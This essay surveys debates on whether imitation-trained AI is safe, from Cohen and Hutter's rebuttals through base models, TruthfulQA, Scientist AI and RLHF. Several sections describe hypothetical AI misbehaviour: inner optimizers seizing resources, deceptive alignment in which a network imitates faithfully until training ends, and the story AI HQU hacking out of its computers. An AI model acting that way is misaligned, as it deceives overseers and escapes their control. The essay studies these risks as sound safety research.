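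The argument works even if the imitator is imperfect. Log loss barely penalizes a rare act that no person would commit, but taking over the world would presumably require many such acts in the right order. If it took 100, and the imitator had an independent 1% chance of doing each, the chance of completing the sequence would be 1 in 10²⁰⁰, so something would have to coordinate the errors. In most of the six arguments that Cohen and Hutter try to refute, this is an inner optimizer, a process inside the trained model that itself searches for ways to reach a goal.

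### Goals and plans inside a predictor

Two of the arguments come from Yudkowsky. His essay *Dreams of Friendliness* (2008) is about "oracles", AI systems that only answer questions. People often told him that an oracle wouldn't need goals. He replied that it would need them to choose what to find out, which methods to try and which response to give. Cohen and Hutter extend the argument to imitators, since predicting what a person will do is also answering a question. A very good predictor may need a part that directs its attention, with accurate prediction as its goal. Most goals are easier to reach with all the world's resources, so this part would try to seize them.

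Cohen and Hutter reply that the director needs some model of what its choices do. Suppose it is deciding whether to review a person's old emails or work through a sum. A small model covers only the computation in progress and how each choice affects the prediction. A larger model also includes the physical computer and any effects the computation might have on the outside world. Both fit everything that has happened so far, because engineers build computers so that a calculation has no noticeable outside effect until it produces its output. The larger model is more complicated and fits no better, so the director should end up with the small one. That model includes no way to affect the outside world, so the director would have no reason to look for one.

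One objection is that the predictor must already understand Earth to predict people, and its own computer is on Earth. But knowledge of Earth covers only the choices that the director actually makes. To compare options, the director must also work out what would follow from choices it doesn't make, and the laws of physics don't specify how to insert those choices into a model. Cohen and Hutter argue that inserting them always adds complexity. They don't estimate how much, and it may be very little for a system that already knows a lot about computers. They also point out that the director's goal is short-term, and the prediction would be due long before the director had conquered the world.

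In 2023, Yudkowsky wrote on Twitter that if a system can simulate a person doing means-end reasoning, the ability to do that reasoning exists somewhere inside it. Cohen and Hutter accept this but don't think it makes the system dangerous. Suppose an imitator simulates someone planning to have computers manufactured by sending emails and spending money from a bank account. Working out which keys to press doesn't produce computers, because someone still has to press them. The plan would take effect by itself only if its steps were changes to the imitator's own memory, and simulating the person doesn't require such a plan.

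This reply works well for a system that only predicts. But an imitator that controls a keyboard presses the keys it expects the person to press, so some of its plans affect the world. Safety then depends on whether the person would have carried out the same plans. Here Cohen and Hutter return to their basic argument that an imitator only needs to reproduce human planning, which is fairly good but a bit lazy, and doesn't involve commandeering every available resource.

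### Predictions from other universes

In 2016, Christiano made a much stranger argument about a hypothetical predictor with unlimited computing power. It considers every program that could have produced its data, and halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length. Some short programs describe whole universes with simple laws, where intelligent life might evolve. The inhabitants might guess that someone outside is using universes like theirs to make predictions. As *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, a later restatement, explains, they would have an incentive to change what their universe outputs to influence decisions outside it. They could match the predictor's data for a long time and then insert a well-timed mistake. In an imitator, the mistake might be an action that no person would take, such as helping to build an AI that serves the inhabitants.

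Christiano and Cohen debated this in 2021 in the comments on Cohen's *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like*. Christiano argued that even if the inhabitants had only a 1% probability of deciding to try, this would put their program at a disadvantage of less than 7 bits. Cohen objected that the inhabitants can't find out how anyone outside reads their universe. In his example, 80 instructions determine what gets written out, each with three possibilities, so there are about 1.5 × 10³⁸ combinations. Christiano answered that the inhabitants could send messages through many channels at once. He thought an outside reader would be more likely to pick up one of these than the feed from some particular camera on Earth.

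Cohen and Hutter make a different objection. To match data from Earth, the inhabitants have to pick Earth from all the worlds that might be important and exploitable, and then the right place on it. A program could make the same random choice directly, without simulating a civilization that makes it. Cohen and Hutter think this program would be much simpler. If it were 30 bits shorter, it would have about a billion times as much weight. The two programs predict the same data until the inhabitants make their deliberate mistake, so no earlier evidence would favour the program that simulates them. Cohen and Hutter add that if Christiano were right, we should also suspect that such beings are producing everything we see.

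The dispute matters less for systems that people can build. Christiano's setup ignores how much computation is needed, and no practical neural network could simulate a universe for long enough to produce a civilization. According to Cohen and Hutter, Christiano thinks the argument could be correct for the advanced AI that people will actually develop, but is unlikely to be.

### An AI that thinks it is in a story

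Gwern Branwen's short story *It Looks Like You’re Trying To Take Over The World* (2022) follows an experimental AI called HQU. During training, HQU reads an old web page about Clippy, an AI that behaves well until it turns on people and makes paperclips. The page fits HQU's own situation, so HQU assigns a 0.001% probability to being Clippy. It also calculates that if it were Clippy, seizing control of its computers would earn it an enormous reward. It starts to favour actions that Clippy would take, and treats this as evidence that it is Clippy. The probability rises to 0.1%, and HQU soon hacks its way out.

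Cohen and Hutter draw an argument about imitators from the story. A model trained on human text might come to treat its own recent output as the opening of a story about a superintelligent AI, and continue the story to its usual ending. They reply that the model's data really came from people, so it has no reason to prefer another explanation unless someone deliberately gives it the start of such a story. Even then, it would continue as a human author would. An author can write that a character took over the world but can't write a plan that would actually work, so the story wouldn't cause a takeover even if the document were connected to the internet.

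This seems right about taking over the world, but it doesn't rule out smaller harms. HQU escapes through a standard attack on a badly written website, and plenty of human authors could describe that attack accurately. An imitator that continued the story with access to a real computer could carry it out. But most of HQU's danger comes from its training on rewards in a huge range of games and tasks, rather than from imitation. That training gives it both a reason to seize control and abilities that no author has. Branwen offered the scenario as plausible rather than likely.

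### Is perfect planning simpler than human planning?

David Krueger's *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (2019) makes a more direct argument. People plan, so a flexible model trained to imitate their decisions, with some preference for simple explanations, should learn a good approximation of their planning, though probably not the exact process. The result might therefore be a planner with somewhat different aims, and power is useful for many different aims. In Krueger's example, a person plans only a limited time ahead, and the AI learns the same process without the limit.

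Suppose the person being imitated is a manager who considers only the next month, and in every recorded decision, the choice that was best for the month was also best in the long run. A planner with a one-month limit and a planner with no limit then predict the recordings equally well, and the second is simpler because it has no limit to specify. If the model could then gain permanent control over all the manager's suppliers by losing money for a month, the planner with the limit would decline, as the manager would, while the planner without a limit would accept.

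Krueger was quite uncertain how much this matters. He noted that mistakes in the imitation might be harmless, and that designers could try to restrict the model to a form that can't plan. He also thought the problem could arise with any data produced by long-term planning, not just when imitating people.

Cohen and Hutter reply that a model has to explain all of its data. Some recorded decisions may happen to be optimal, but most are not, and a model in which people plan perfectly in a few special situations and like ordinary humans the rest of the time would be oddly complicated. It is also unclear how anyone could assemble a training set of purely optimal decisions, because people generally can't recognize them. They also think the argument confuses two kinds of competence. Someone who spends hours on the wording of a paper is working very hard at a goal, but doesn't first take over the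 world to make sure of achieving it. A model that predicted such a takeover would predict the person's behaviour badly.

A defender of imitation had already made a similar point to Krueger online. Suppose a Bayesian predictor includes, for every possible goal, the hypothesis that the person being imitated pursues it with superhuman planning. These hypotheses predict dramatic actions that the person never takes. If one of them gave each of ten recorded decisions a thousandth of the probability that ordinary human planning gave it, its weight relative to ordinary planning would fall by a factor of 10³⁰. A hypothesis with human-like planning and a slightly wrong goal might survive, but it would be much less dangerous.

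Krueger called this a very good argument but wasn't sure how decisive it was, because he expected the learner to be a neural network, not a Bayesian predictor. He pictured networks learning through occasional "aha" moments, when they find a general explanation, mixed with something like memorization of the cases that don't fit. A network might discover planning first and only later learn that people plan over limited periods, using rules of thumb and under restrictions. There could be a dangerous period in between, when the network plans but not yet the way a person does.

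In ordinary imitation learning, this period would be fairly safe if it ended before anyone used the model, since a network training on recordings doesn't act on the world. Cohen and Hutter expect it to end, because training should find any small change to the network that would explain the data better. But Krueger's picture also suggests a problem that could last. A network might keep a general planner, memorize a long list of cases in which people do something else, and use the planner in any situation not on the list. More data makes this less likely, since the list gets longer while a general account of human limits stays the same size. However, the recordings will contain very few chances to seize enormous power, so they provide little direct evidence about the situation that matters most.

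Jessica Taylor, who had worked on MIRI's imitation research, thought this error would be easy to catch, because even a fairly simple distinguisher could predict that a person who has never tried to take over an AI lab by force probably won't do it in a new situation. Taylor expected the real problems to be subtler than an imitator that misunderstands how people make decisions. Krueger answered that he was worried about systems people might actually build in the coming decades, and he didn't expect that a distinguisher good enough to guarantee a faithful copy would be ready by a deadline.

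### Deceptive alignment

Neither more data nor a better distinguisher would help if the planner knew about its training and behaved well to get through it. This is deceptive alignment, which Hubinger and four colleagues described in a 2019 paper on learned optimization. In Cohen and Hutter's version for imitators, training could produce either of two networks. One works out what a person would do and gives the corresponding probabilities. The other contains an inner optimizer with a goal of its own, and with three beliefs:

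- It is part of a program running on a machine on Earth.
- During training, its outputs affect how its parameters change.
- After training, its outputs will affect the world.

If the optimizer acts on its own goal during training, the updates will change it, so it has a reason to imitate people perfectly until training ends and only then pursue the goal. Until then, this deceptive network has the same log loss on every recording as an honest one, so training has no basis for favoring the honest one. The Bayesian imitator of Cohen and colleagues would ask the human demonstrator what to do as soon as an honest model and a deceptive one disagreed, but a single network has no second model to compare with.

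Cohen and Hutter point out that the 2019 paper claimed only that deceptive alignment could happen, and that its examples were agents trained by reinforcement learning. Hubinger says the reasoning applies to any kind of machine learning. Cohen and Hutter think imitation is different enough to need its own argument, and they see two faults in the one they reconstructed.

One fault is that training gives an inner optimizer little reason to form the three beliefs. Training keeps the optimizer only if it helps predict people, and it can do that without any idea of a world that continues after the next update. It has never observed its outputs affecting anything outside the network. It also doesn't need to identify itself with any particular object. Present-day planning programs compare the consequences of their possible actions without a concept of themselves, and there seems to be no theoretical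 limit on how well they can do this. Cohen and Hutter conclude that an optimizer with all three beliefs is more complicated, and so less likely to emerge, than the argument assumes.

This is weaker for a network trained on a large part of the internet, which contains many descriptions of how such networks are trained and used. Some of the knowledge in the list would help it predict that text. It would still have to connect the knowledge to its own outputs, which Cohen and Hutter would again count as added complexity. As with the attention director, they don't measure how much.

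The other fault is that the optimizer would have trouble surviving its training. To imitate well, a deceptive network must include some part that works out what a person would do. The optimizer's only useful job is to approve that part's answers. If it ever withholds approval, the loss goes up and training weakens whatever was responsible. If it always approves, a fixed "yes" would do just as well. Cohen and Hutter expect training to simplify the optimizer away or to give its parameters something more useful to do, such as spotting cases where the first guess about the person is wrong. The optimizer can't prevent this, because its only real choice, whether to approve, gives it almost no control over how thousands or millions of parameters change.

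Training won't necessarily remove the optimizer just because it is useless, though. When approval is already certain, the loss puts little direct pressure on the part of the network that produces it. The optimizer would then decay only as fast as training reused its parameters or favoured a simpler network. Cohen and Hutter say that this is not a knockdown argument, and that they trust arguments that don't depend on how a network is built more.

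One complication is that the optimizer and the part that imitates people may overlap if the network uses the same parameters in several places. Cohen and Hutter compare this to a network that learns to name the subject of a picture and the artist of a recording. If its training stops including recordings, its ability to name artists will fade as the shared parameters adapt to pictures. They argue that the ability to decide whether to imitate should likewise fade when the answer is always yes.

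The comparison fits only part of an inner optimizer. People plan, so a network that imitates them has to plan too, and the optimizer could use that same planning ability, which training would keep in use. Only the optimizer's separate goal and its check on whether training is over would go unused, and these might take up very little of the network. Such sharing is plausible, since language models already reuse the same parameters at every position in a text. Cohen and Hutter have good reason to doubt that deceptive alignment is the normal result of imitation, but their argument does not show how quickly training would remove a small hidden goal that relies on the same planning the network uses to imitate people.

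### Learning for months, as people do

Steven Byrnes raised an independent objection in an online reply to a researcher whose safety plan relied on the conclusion that pure imitation is probably safe. He was concerned that a system restricted to pure imitation would be much less capable, because people keep learning for years, whereas an imitator stops once it is trained. Its developers would have to add some other way of learning, and the safety argument wouldn't cover the resulting system.

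In *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, where Byrnes doubts that a language model can imitate Joe's month of study, he makes the same point about a program that learns the Atari game Breakout from scratch. The program changes its own parameters after its mistakes and becomes very good over a million rounds. Suppose a transformer, the kind of network behind language models, trains on a record of the whole process. Its parameters are then frozen, and it has to continue as the program would. An ideal predictor with unlimited computing power could do this because it would find the program's learning rule, but a transformer can only settle on the fixed network that comes closest. Byrnes accepts that transformers can imitate a few steps of learning with fixed parameters, and so perhaps what a group of people would work out in a minute, but not what they would work out in a century.

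Byrnes proposed a test with AlphaZero, a program that learns chess by playing against itself. AlphaZero would train until it reached an Elo rating of 2500, about the level of a human grandmaster, and every stage would be recorded. A transformer would then be trained on the records and frozen, and it would have to continue the improvement to 3500. A player rated 2500 would expect to score about 3 points in 1,000 games against one rated 3500. Byrnes was sure that the transformer couldn't do it. The other researcher at first agreed, but then said that future imitation learners could, if they had access to the game and played about as many games as AlphaZero.

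Branwen thought Byrnes was overestimating the difficulty. A language model could write out a Go position with an estimated value for each of the 361 points, imagine some likely moves, and correct its estimates based on what followed. Branwen calculated that about 200 such positions would fit in the context window of a leading model at the time. But in this scheme the model also trains on the corrected estimates, which changes its parameters. Byrnes said he didn't particularly disagree, because his point was that something has to update the parameters. Once that happens, the model is learning from its own search results rather than from a person.

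The other researcher wanted to avoid this by improving imitation, so that a model would faithfully copy people, including how they learn, over much longer periods. If that worked, it would preserve the safety argument. Byrnes doesn't think it can work, for the same reason as in the Breakout example.

He illustrated the danger of the alternative with Pac-Man. If an agent first learns from people who are always nice to the ghosts and then improves by reinforcement learning on the score, it will soon stop being nice to the ghosts. Similarly, a boat that had learned CoastRunners by copying people could end up back in the lagoon if it were then trained on the score.

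Developers have strong reasons to add such learning. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI, agreed with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the lack of continual learning was a major obstacle to truly general AI. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, has already used reinforcement learning on its customers' sessions to update its model as often as every five hours. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Downes, 2026) describes a model that adjusts its own parameters, though it was tested only on repairing a deliberately damaged version of itself, a much smaller task than mastering a new field over several months. These efforts make frozen parameters look more like a design choice than a permanent limit. They also support Byrnes's point about safety, because the new learning isn't done by copying a person.

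Developers might hope to keep a system close to a trusted imitator during further training by penalizing it for diverging. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, which Cohen and Hutter wrote with Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, argues that this safeguard is unreliable when the imitator is a Bayesian predictor, partly because the imitator gives some probability to acts that its demonstrator would never commit. If the imitator gives such an act a probability of 1 in 1,000, a system that commits it every time has a KL divergence from the imitator of only ln 1,000, or 6.9, so a large enough reward would outweigh the penalty.

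Cohen and Hutter don't claim such mixed systems are safe. They think highly competent agents trained to plan over the long term could well cause human extinction, and they want regulators to restrict those agents while treating imitators more leniently. If Byrnes is right, few of the most capable systems would qualify for leniency.

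## GPT-3 and other base models: learning to predict human text

Researchers built few of the imitators described so far, and only on a small scale. The closest thing to a general imitator came from ordinary work on language models, whose developers were not trying to copy anyone in particular.

In 2020, OpenAI released GPT-3, a model trained on filtered web pages and other text. Its largest version has 175 billion parameters. GPT-3 is a base model, meaning it was trained only to predict the next token. Any text can supply examples for this training, so nobody has to label anything. *Simulators* (2022), an essay by the pseudonymous researcher Janus, uses the sentence "The answer is a question". Given "The", the model has to predict "answer"; given "The answer", it has to predict "is", and so on.

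This is behaviour cloning, with the text so far as the state and the next token as the action. But it doesn't much resemble what safety researchers had proposed. Taylor and colleagues wanted to copy one trusted person, and Cohen imagined a household that took turns at a computer. GPT-3 copies a huge number of authors, whom nobody chose for their judgement or kindness. Its training data are also just text, with no direct record of what those authors saw, wanted or did.

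A user decides which of these authors GPT-3 resembles by supplying a prompt, the text that it continues. If the prompt reads like the start of a legal brief, the model writes like a lawyer, and if it reads like an angry forum post, the model continues angrily. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes the prompt as evoking a "persona", which needn't be benevolent, and points out that developers can't foresee every prompt. Even at best, a base model is much less constrained than Christiano's copycat, which was supposed to do only what its user would do. The base model might do anything that any of the writers in its training data would do.

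### Learning popular mistakes

A model that copies strangers also copies their false beliefs. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) measured this with 817 questions that some people would get wrong because of a common misconception. The questions cover 38 categories, including health, law and conspiracies. Lin and colleagues tested an initial set on the largest GPT-3 and dropped the questions it consistently got right, which left 437. They then wrote another 380 without testing them. They counted an answer as truthful if it didn't assert anything false, so "No comment" passed, and they scored informativeness separately.

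A person with internet access and about two minutes per question gave truthful answers to 94% of a sample of 250. The best model, the largest GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged it to be truthful, managed 58%. With the standard prompt, the four sizes of GPT-3 answered as follows:

| Parameters | True and informative | True but uninformative | False |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million | 14% | 23% | 63% |
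| 1.3 billion | 19% | 13% | 68% |
| 6.7 billion | 19% | 4% | 76% |
| 175 billion | 18% | 2% | 80% |

When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest model answered that you smash a mirror, and the largest answered that you will have seven years of bad luck. A larger model predicts text better, and people often write about bad luck after a question like that. The table also shows that the larger models mostly replaced empty answers with false ones, while giving at least as many useful true answers.

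The questions were selected to make the largest GPT-3 fail, so its poor score was expected, but the selection doesn't explain the whole trend. Another family of models, GPT-Neo/J, wasn't used to select the questions, and its truthfulness still fell from 44% at the smallest size to 27% at the largest. When Lin and colleagues changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia or common sense, larger models did better. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) takes the result as a sign that the training objective doesn't inherently favor truth.

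The prompt made a large difference. The largest GPT-3 answered truthfully 12.5% of the time with a prompt that encouraged falsehoods, 20% with the standard prompt, and 58% with a prompt that encouraged truthfulness. Much of the improvement over the standard prompt came from answers that avoided the question, though, since only 21% of the answers were both true and informative even with the prompt that encouraged truthfulness.

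Computer code has the same problem. Lin and colleagues mention versions of GPT-3 that were trained on code from GitHub and learned to produce buggy programs. If a program contains careless mistakes, a careless programmer probably wrote it, so the rest of it probably contains mistakes too. A model trained only to predict should therefore continue poor code with more poor code, even if it can write correct code when given a beginning without mistakes.

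Newer models soon did better on TruthfulQA, and two of the improvements stayed close to imitation. DeepMind filtered the training text for its model Gopher more heavily to favor high-quality scientific sources, which amounts to choosing better demonstrators. Anthropic trained a model to behave as though it always had a prompt that encouraged helpful, honest and harmless answers. OpenAI's InstructGPT learned from people's preferences, and its WebGPT, the best of the four, could search the web. Among the largest models, truthfulness began to rise with size again on a multiple-choice version of the test, but slowly. A simple extrapolation gave an InstructGPT with 10²⁰ parameters a score of only 48%, though Lin and colleagues expected faster progress in practice. Their original finding is about models that only predict web text, so it is weak evidence about the chatbots people use now.

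### Imitator, simulator or predictor?

A base model is not obviously an imitator. In *Simulators*, Janus objects that the term "behaviour cloning" suggests a single demonstrator. Most prompts that produce coherent text never occurred in the training data. The model can continue them because it has learned how language fits together, and it can write as people who never existed, in situations nobody has described. Janus calls the model a "simulator" and the characters it writes "simulacra". The comparison is to physics, with the model as the laws and the characters as things that move according to them.

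On this view, a base model doesn't have the goals of the characters it writes. It can write both sides of an argument, or a villain's plan and then the villain's defeat. Janus also saw no reason for a base model to develop goals about prediction itself, such as making future text easier to predict. The model's own output plays no part in its training, so training can't reward it for influencing what comes next.

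This preserves the original safety case's reliance on not rewarding results. That case also depended on whom the system copies, and this part no longer holds because a prompt can call up a character with any goals. Janus also limited the claim to a GPT that is "inner-aligned", meaning that training has produced a network that only predicts. Cohen and Hutter had to argue for that condition when they replied to the case for deceptive alignment.

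Yudkowsky rejected both names in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023). He was answering people who thought that a model trained on human text couldn't become more intelligent than the people who wrote it. One of his examples is a list of products, each followed by its two prime factors. The difficulty of factoring is familiar from MIRI's imitators, but Yudkowsky used it to show what training rewards. Suppose a writer picks pairs of two-digit primes, multiplies them, and always lists the smaller prime first, so that one line reads 8633, 89, 97. A model that guesses evenly among the 21 two-digit primes has a log loss of 3.04 on "89", while one that can factor 8633 has a loss of 0. Training therefore favours the ability to factor, even though the writer only had to multiply.

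The same gap appears in more ordinary writing. Scientists find out how an experiment went by running it, whereas a model reading their paper has to predict the results section from what came before. People spend hours revising a paragraph that the model has to predict token by token. Yudkowsky also distinguished making a mistake from predicting one. An actress who can predict your mistakes and make them while playing you isn't as prone to error as you are.

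He concluded that predicting text is a harder task than "being an actual human", so training keeps rewarding improvement beyond the human level. He also thought it would be surprising if a system trained on such a different and harder task ended up thinking as people do. He disliked the word "simulator" because he guessed that most of the work lies in figuring out exactly who is talking, and much less in playing the part.

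A published reply accepted that the training doesn't cap a model's ability at the human level, but called the comparison of difficulty confused. Human brains also learn partly by trying to reduce errors in their predictions of what the senses will report. Perfectly predicting the signals from a person's retina would be about as hard as perfectly predicting the internet, because both would require understanding nearly everything. Neither people nor language models come close to perfection, and the reply attributed any differences in how they think to their different data, structures and limits. Yudkowsky answered that he had never meant to compare perfect performance on the two tasks and was only rebutting the claim that imitation can't exceed its source.

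*Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs*, an essay that the reply cites, maps the terms of the simulators view onto those of predictive processing, a theory of the brain. A simulator corresponds to the theory's generative model, and a language model's predictive loss to the brain's prediction error. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* makes a similar point with evidence from inside a network. Anthropic's researchers found that its model Claude predicts line breaks by tracking its position in a line with helix-shaped curves in a six-dimensional space. The essay notes that neuroscientists use equally strange shapes to describe the brain cells that track location.

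The reply seems right that the difficulty of a task doesn't determine how a system performs it. Researchers therefore have to examine base models to find out how human-like they are. Yudkowsky's first conclusion holds either way, but it describes what the training rewards, and a real network may fall far short of that. He acknowledged, for example, that GPT models can't factor large numbers. One reviewer of his essay wrote that by 2024 the capabilities of a model trained only on human text were an "academic" question, because developers had added so many other kinds of training.

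For safety, the most important part of the argument is the difference between what the network can do and what it writes. A base model that continues a mediocre writer's text should produce mediocre text, even if the network could do better. Cohen and Hutter's case for the safety of imitation rests on outputs that match the human's in this way. It offers less reassurance about abilities that a different prompt, or later training on rewards, might bring out.

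Yudkowsky had approached the same subject from the opposite direction a year earlier, in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to be catastrophic. In point 32, he argued that words expose only the surface of human thought and that the processes underneath can't be put into any dataset. He therefore thought it hard and "probably impossible" to train a powerful system entirely by imitating words, unless the system was powerful enough to contain "inner intelligences" that work out what people are thinking. He thought such a system would no longer be imitating human thought.

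Together, the two arguments imply that if text leaves out most of the thinking behind it, a model can predict it well only by reconstructing what is missing, possibly in its own way. Christiano had raised a small version of this problem, in which a driver brakes at the sound of a horn but the AI has only a camera. However, people also write down much of their reasoning, in proofs, textbooks and arguments with each other, and point 32 gives no estimate of how much ability depends on the reasoning they leave out. The success of later models doesn't settle this question, because their developers didn't rely on imitation alone.

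### Better chess than the players it copied

An imitator can surpass its demonstrators without any such reconstruction, by avoiding their mistakes. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) showed this with small language models trained on records of online chess games. The records gave only the moves and the result as text, without the board, the rules or the players' ratings. One model trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and a third up to 1500.

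The researchers then varied the temperature, a setting that controls how a model chooses among possible moves. At a temperature of 1, the model picks each move as often as its predicted probability implies, and as the temperature nears 0, it almost always picks the most probable move. At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on games by players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500, well above any player in their training data.

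For example, suppose three players meet openings, middlegames and endgames equally often, and every position offers four moves. Each player always finds the best move in a different phase of the game and moves at random in the other two. Each finds the best move half the time, since 1, ¼ and ¼ average to ½. A model that has learned the three players' combined habits gives the best move a probability of ½ in every position and each of the others a probability of 1/6. If it draws moves in proportion to these probabilities, it also finds the best move half the time, but if it always takes the most probable move, it finds the best move every time.

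Zhang and colleagues proved that the first result holds generally. When every expert contributes equally in every position, a model that matches their combined probabilities scores exactly their average, so it can't beat the best of them. A low temperature changes this by turning the model's probabilities into a majority vote. In the chess games, the benefit came mostly from a few positions, presumably ones where a weak player might blunder. Lowering the temperature raised the model's estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points per move on average, but by more than 5 in some positions.

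The model trained on players rated up to 1500 didn't surpass them. Zhang and colleagues think this is because stronger players' moves vary less, which leaves fewer individual errors to cancel out. They found less variety in the higher-rated groups' moves, but could measure it only in common positions, mainly in openings and endgames.

A vote can't correct a mistake that most people share. The models in TruthfulQA also took the most probable token at each step, and they answered the question about broken mirrors with the superstition. Low temperature removes only the errors that people make separately. Zhang and colleagues say that their experiment shows only the removal of errors, not a model finding solutions that no human expert could devise.

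Bengio and colleagues describe other ways for imitators to exceed people. A model can draw on more knowledge than any one person has, work much faster and use search programs. Millions of copies can also exchange information far more quickly than people can talk. A model with these advantages might be dangerous even if it copied only ordinary human goals, because some people deceive others and most don't want to die.

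### Explaining what people write

Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and his colleagues therefore proposed building AI that explains people instead of imitating them. Their "Scientist AI" would have no goals of its own and would consist of two parts. A world model would generate theories that account for the data, and an inference machine would use those theories to estimate the probability that a statement is true.

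A Scientist AI would treat a popular falsehood differently from a base model. Suppose a million web pages state that breaking a mirror brings bad luck. Training on each page raises the probability that a base model gives those words. A Scientist AI would record that a million people made the claim and look for the reason they made it. If the best explanation is that people repeat an old superstition, they would have written the same thing whether or not it was true, so another million pages would barely raise the probability that it is true.

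*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out the current version. Before training, the developers would convert most text into records of who claimed what, and when. They would state something as a fact only if it had been directly measured, computed or proven. The system could treat unproven statements as hypotheses and estimate their probabilities. Training would never depend on what happened after anyone used the system's answers. Separate code would handle any actions and withhold an answer if the predicted risk of harm was too high.

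The argument for safety resembles Cohen and Hutter's point that a takeover would need many coordinated errors (Cohen also co-wrote this paper). To cause serious harm, a predictor would have to underestimate danger in a coordinated way across many questions. Bengio and colleagues argue that such predictors make up a tiny fraction of those that training could produce, and that nothing in the training steers towards them. Under these and other assumptions, they prove that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. The proof doesn't cover deliberate misuse, or honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), from LawZero, the nonprofit where Bengio leads this work, adds that the proof doesn't by itself cover agents built on top of the predictor.

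Nobody has yet shown that sorting claims from facts will work. The paper lists what the sorting must achieve but gives no algorithm for it. A deeper difficulty is the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which Christiano and two colleagues posed in 2021. A system might treat "x is true" as meaning "a well-informed person would say x", which is different when well-informed people are wrong. Bengio and colleagues answer that the whole pattern of evidence has to determine the meaning, since the wording alone can't.

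The podcaster Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio in April 2026, reported that critics doubted the approach would be so sound in practice and worried that it would arrive too late to matter. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues had proposed a short-term version in case of delay, in which an existing language model would be fine-tuned to estimate the risks of other systems' actions. The full version would be trained from scratch to avoid picking up human-like tendencies. This would add to the delay, because it gives up the head start that other developers get from imitating human text.

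## InstructGPT: from copying demonstrations to optimizing human preferences

Most developers kept imitation of human text as a starting point, then added a reward. They showed people several outputs from a model and asked which was best. A second model learned to predict these choices, and its score became the reward for the first. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Christiano co-wrote all three of the OpenAI papers that applied it to language models between 2019 and 2022. RLHF is clearly related to his idea of approval-directed agents, in which a person rates the agent's actions instead of demonstrating the task.

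In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) weren't satisfied with imitation because log loss doesn't distinguish important errors from unimportant ones. Suppose a model gives "big" and "large" each a probability of one half as the writer's next word. Its loss on that word is 0.69. Its loss is also 0.69 if it is equally unsure whether the writer will say that a meeting is on Tuesday or Thursday, though only a mistake about the day would bother a reader. Much of what a model learns under log loss is therefore the writer's habits. Log loss also rewards a model as much for reproducing bad demonstrations as for reproducing good ones.

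People can often recognize a better answer than they could write or would bother to write. Unlike demonstrations, comparisons make use of this ability.

### Summaries that people preferred to their own

Stiennon and colleagues tested this on posts from the website Reddit, whose authors sometimes add a short summary for people who don't want to read the whole thing. They kept 123,169 posts with summaries of 24 to 48 tokens. A language model first learned to predict these summaries by ordinary imitation. Then hired labellers compared pairs of summaries, mostly written by models, and a reward model learned to give each summary y of a post x a score r(x, y) that fits the labellers' choices:

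P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x, A) − r(x, B)))).

If two summaries have equal scores, labellers should be equally likely to prefer either. If one scores 1 point higher, they should prefer it 73% of the time, and if it scores 2 points higher, 88%. Reinforcement learning then trained the summarizer to get higher scores.

Labellers preferred the summaries of a rewarded model with 1.3 billion parameters to the original authors' summaries 61% of the time, compared with 43% for an imitator ten times as large. With 6.7 billion parameters, the rewarded model was still preferred about 65% of the time after a correction for its longer summaries. Labellers also graded summaries from 1 to 7. The 6.7-billion-parameter imitator's summaries did nearly as well as the ones it was trained to copy, getting the top grade 20% of the time against 23% for the original authors' summaries. The rewarded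 model's summaries got the top grade 45% of the time.

The demonstrators here were Reddit users summarizing their own posts, probably in a hurry, and better writers would have been harder to beat. Stiennon and colleagues couldn't afford to collect an equal amount of high-quality demonstrations, so they didn't find out how much of the gain they would have got by imitating better writers. The comparisons were also expensive, taking thousands of hours of labellers' time.

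Labellers also have to judge summaries by the right criteria. An earlier attempt, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), reported that labellers preferred its model's summaries of Reddit posts to human-written ones 96% of the time. But the model had mostly learned to copy, taking whole sentences from the post 71% of the time. Labellers even preferred the post's first three sentences to the human summary 97% of the time. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some labellers were mainly checking for copying, since this is quick and copied sentences are usually accurate. In the 2020 project, the researchers trained labellers more closely and monitored their work. Labellers then agreed with researchers on 77% of comparisons, about as often as researchers agreed with each other.

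### Three stages

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the method to almost anything a customer might ask of GPT-3. As a base model, GPT-3 often failed to do what people asked. When told in French to write a short story about a frog that travels to ancient Greece, it wrote three more story assignments, presumably because assignments often come in lists. OpenAI called the retrained models InstructGPT. About 40 contractors supplied the human data, and the training had three stages:

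| Stage | Prompts | What people provide | What the model learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) | about 13,000 | A written answer | To predict that answer, by log loss |
| Reward model | about 33,000 | A ranking of 4 to 9 model answers | To predict which of two answers people prefer |
| Reinforcement learning | about 31,000 | Nothing new | To write answers that the reward model scores highly |

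In the first stage, the model simply imitates chosen demonstrators instead of the whole internet. In the second, each prompt yields many comparisons, because a ranking of nine answers contains 36. The third stage needs only prompts, so it can continue without anyone reading the answers.

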